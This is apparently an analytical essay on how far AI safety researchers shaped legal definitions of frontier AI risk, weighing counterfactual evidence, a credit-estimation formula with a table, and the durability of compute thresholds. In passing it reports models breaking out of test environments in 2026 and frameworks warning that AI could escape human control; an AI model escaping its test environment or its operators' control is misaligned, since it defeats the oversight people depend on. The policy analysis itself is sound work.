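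It is hard to establish how much a campaign's methods contributed to its result. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compare two well-funded American campaigns with similar strategies. One helped to pass health reform in 2010, while the other sought a limit on carbon emissions and never got its bill to the Senate floor. They suggest that luck may explain much of the difference. An evaluator who looked only at the health campaign would probably have credited its methods for the success.

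### Testing whether a definition would have come anyway

Four kinds of evidence can narrow the answer:

- Reused wording shows where a text came from, as with the British definition of frontier AI that matched a GovAI blog post. It doesn't show what officials would have used otherwise, and it is less useful across languages. Zhao notes, for instance, that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.
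- Dated drafts, such as the Council's 2022 texts on general-purpose AI, show what officials already had before the researchers' text appeared.
- Interviews can reveal why officials chose one proposal over another, though participants have reasons to exaggerate their part or play it down.
- Places where the advocates were absent come closest to an experiment.

In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework warning that AI could help people make weapons and could escape human control. This shows that such fears can take hold under a very different government, but not that they would have done so without the same international network, which Chinese officials had been in contact with. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It credits the Bletchley summit and the 2023 statement on extinction with making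 AI safety a legitimate policy priority, though one that ranked below economic growth. Internationally connected policy entrepreneurs then set up a Chinese counterpart to the British and American institutes. A Cambridge researcher also co-led the World Internet Conference report on frontier AI, which sets no compute threshold.

The United Nations is a better test, because few safety organisations work there. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of a French think tank on AI safety, reports a word search of 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, biological risk in 32 and "takeover" in one. The author wants more money for advocacy, and the word count is crude, since "cyber" covers every kind of computer security and "takeover" is only one term for losing control. Still, the gap is too large for vocabulary alone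 to explain. The author also reports that the latest G7 ministerial declaration included cyberattacks and weapons but not loss of control.

The concerns of security agencies probably explain part of this pattern. These agencies worried about hackers and biological weapons long before ChatGPT, and some accounts attribute the June 2026 order more to those worries than to any argument from safety researchers. No agency had a similar history of worrying about AI that evades its operators.

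Officials might also have arrived at a compute threshold without safety researchers. The Commerce Department was already treating computing power as something to control in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Companies that faced rules for every foundation model also had a reason to propose a cutoff that spared most of their products, as Microsoft did in Brussels. But the companies were not fully independent of the safety researchers, because staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the 2023 white paper. Without safety researchers, companies would have lacked some of the people who told them what to ask for.

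ChatGPT would certainly have put AI on the agenda without safety researchers, but it did not determine what lawmakers would fear. The best available guide to what lawmakers might have written without those researchers is the European Parliament's text of June 2023, which covered a wide range of harms and had no separate tier for the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying in Brussels for two years by then, so safety advocates may have influenced even this text. Schiff found that federal documents from before 2021 rarely mentioned safety advocates' concerns, which shows that officials were not already moving toward them.

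The evidence suggests that without safety researchers, rules on AI-assisted hacking would have come at about the same time, and some kind of size threshold perhaps a year or two later. Loss of control is the part of the definition that depended most on these researchers, because until the summer of 2026 little else brought it to legislators' attention.

### A rough estimate of credit

People who fund campaigns often express credit as years of earlier adoption multiplied by the value of each year. Freitas-Groff cites one estimate that assumed each ballot initiative brought a policy forward by four years, and another that put the gain from a campaign on coal plants at 18 months. For a law on catastrophic AI risk, the calculation might be

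credit = years earlier × (chance of disaster × damage × share prevented − yearly cost).

Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the law prevents a tenth of that expected loss and costs companies $50 million a year, its net benefit is $50 million a year. If safety researchers brought the law forward by two years, they get credit for $100 million. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes when two of them vary.

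| Share of expected loss prevented | Six months earlier | Two years earlier | Five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$20 million | −$80 million | −$200 million |
| 5% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $25 million | $100 million | $250 million |

The number of years affects only the size of the result. Whether the researchers did good or harm depends on whether the law prevents at least 5% of the expected loss, the minimum that justifies its cost here. For someone who thinks the disaster is ten times as likely, the minimum is 0.5%.

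The formula also assumes the law would eventually have passed anyway and that every year is worth the same. But a reporting duty was probably worth more in 2026, when models were breaking out of test environments, than in 2023. Freitas-Groff thinks campaigners have greatly underestimated how long a narrow win can matter, which would make five years far too short. But his caveats about negotiable and prominent policies apply to AI, and changes in the technology could make a definition obsolete long before anyone repeals it.

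Credit of this kind can't simply be added up across groups. If a law needed both GovAI's definition and RAND's access to officials, each group could truthfully claim the whole $100 million. If either contribution would have been enough, neither group could claim any of it, because the law would have passed without its help. A funder who adds up several groups' claims may therefore pay for the same two years more than once.

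### Influence that may not have lasted

In *Existential Risk*, a 2025 thesis at William & Mary, Daniel Kalish concluded that AI safety experts had failed to gain lasting influence in either the United States or China. His study covered both countries from 2015 to 2024. He found that the experts had many attributes of an epistemic community, but argued that competition between the two powers had pushed them aside. American officials were receptive under President Biden and then turned to deregulation, while China's leaders put ideological conformity and national security first.

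The thesis dates from April 2025, before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws and before the EU's code of practice was complete. Its conclusion holds up best for federal duties on developers, which had disappeared by then and have not returned, and less well for definitions. Competition with China also had a more mixed effect than Kalish expected, since it appears in the AI Action Plan as a reason to test frontier models.

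In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at a German think tank, put more of the blame on the advocates' own choices. He argued that they had tried to do too much with the policy window that ChatGPT opened. To save the EU's AI Act at the last minute, they joined a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. In California, the actors' union endorsed SB 1047, so opponents could present the bill as an attempt to protect jobs by slowing AI down. Elsewhere, support from leading developers led to the opposite accusation, that large companies were writing rules to suit themselves.

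Opponents also learned to organise from these fights. Leicht expected the critics of SB 1047 to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and which arguments worked. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

Leicht also objected that regulating dangers in advance imposes costs at once, while the benefits are invisible. Patashnik blames the same pattern for the early troubles of the Affordable Care Act. Vivid warnings can also backfire. Leicht thought some advocates had given officials an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and had lost credibility when early tests found little effect. By 2026 several developers could no longer rule out that their models might give such help, so the warnings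 look more premature than mistaken.

Leicht would have used the first window to build institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which attract less opposition than binding rules. Events have supported much of this argument. President Trump revoked Biden's order seven weeks after the article appeared, while the American institute survived under another name and signed up more companies. Leicht also doubted that the early campaigns had made comprehensive legislation by 2028 much more likely. State laws and the federal bills of 2026 count against that judgement, though Congress has not yet passed any of the bills.

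### The price of a definition that lasts

A reader of Freitas-Groff's findings pointed out that bad policies would persist as long as good ones. Advocates who write a flawed definition into law may therefore spend years trying to remove it. The head of the French think tank replies that AI policy is already partisan and its rules already flawed, so being cautious would now protect little. That is a fair answer to people who would do nothing, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to word a statute.

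Congress took eight years to change the $50 billion bank threshold, even though both parties were willing. If California took as long to change SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would stand until 2033. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would halve 12 times in that period. A developer could then match a 2025 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, some 4,000 times less than the threshold. At the slowest rate in the estimated range, one halving every 14 months, the developer would still need over 100 times less compute than the threshold. Nobody can be sure that either trend will continue, which is a reason to let someone adjust the threshold, as the European Commission can.
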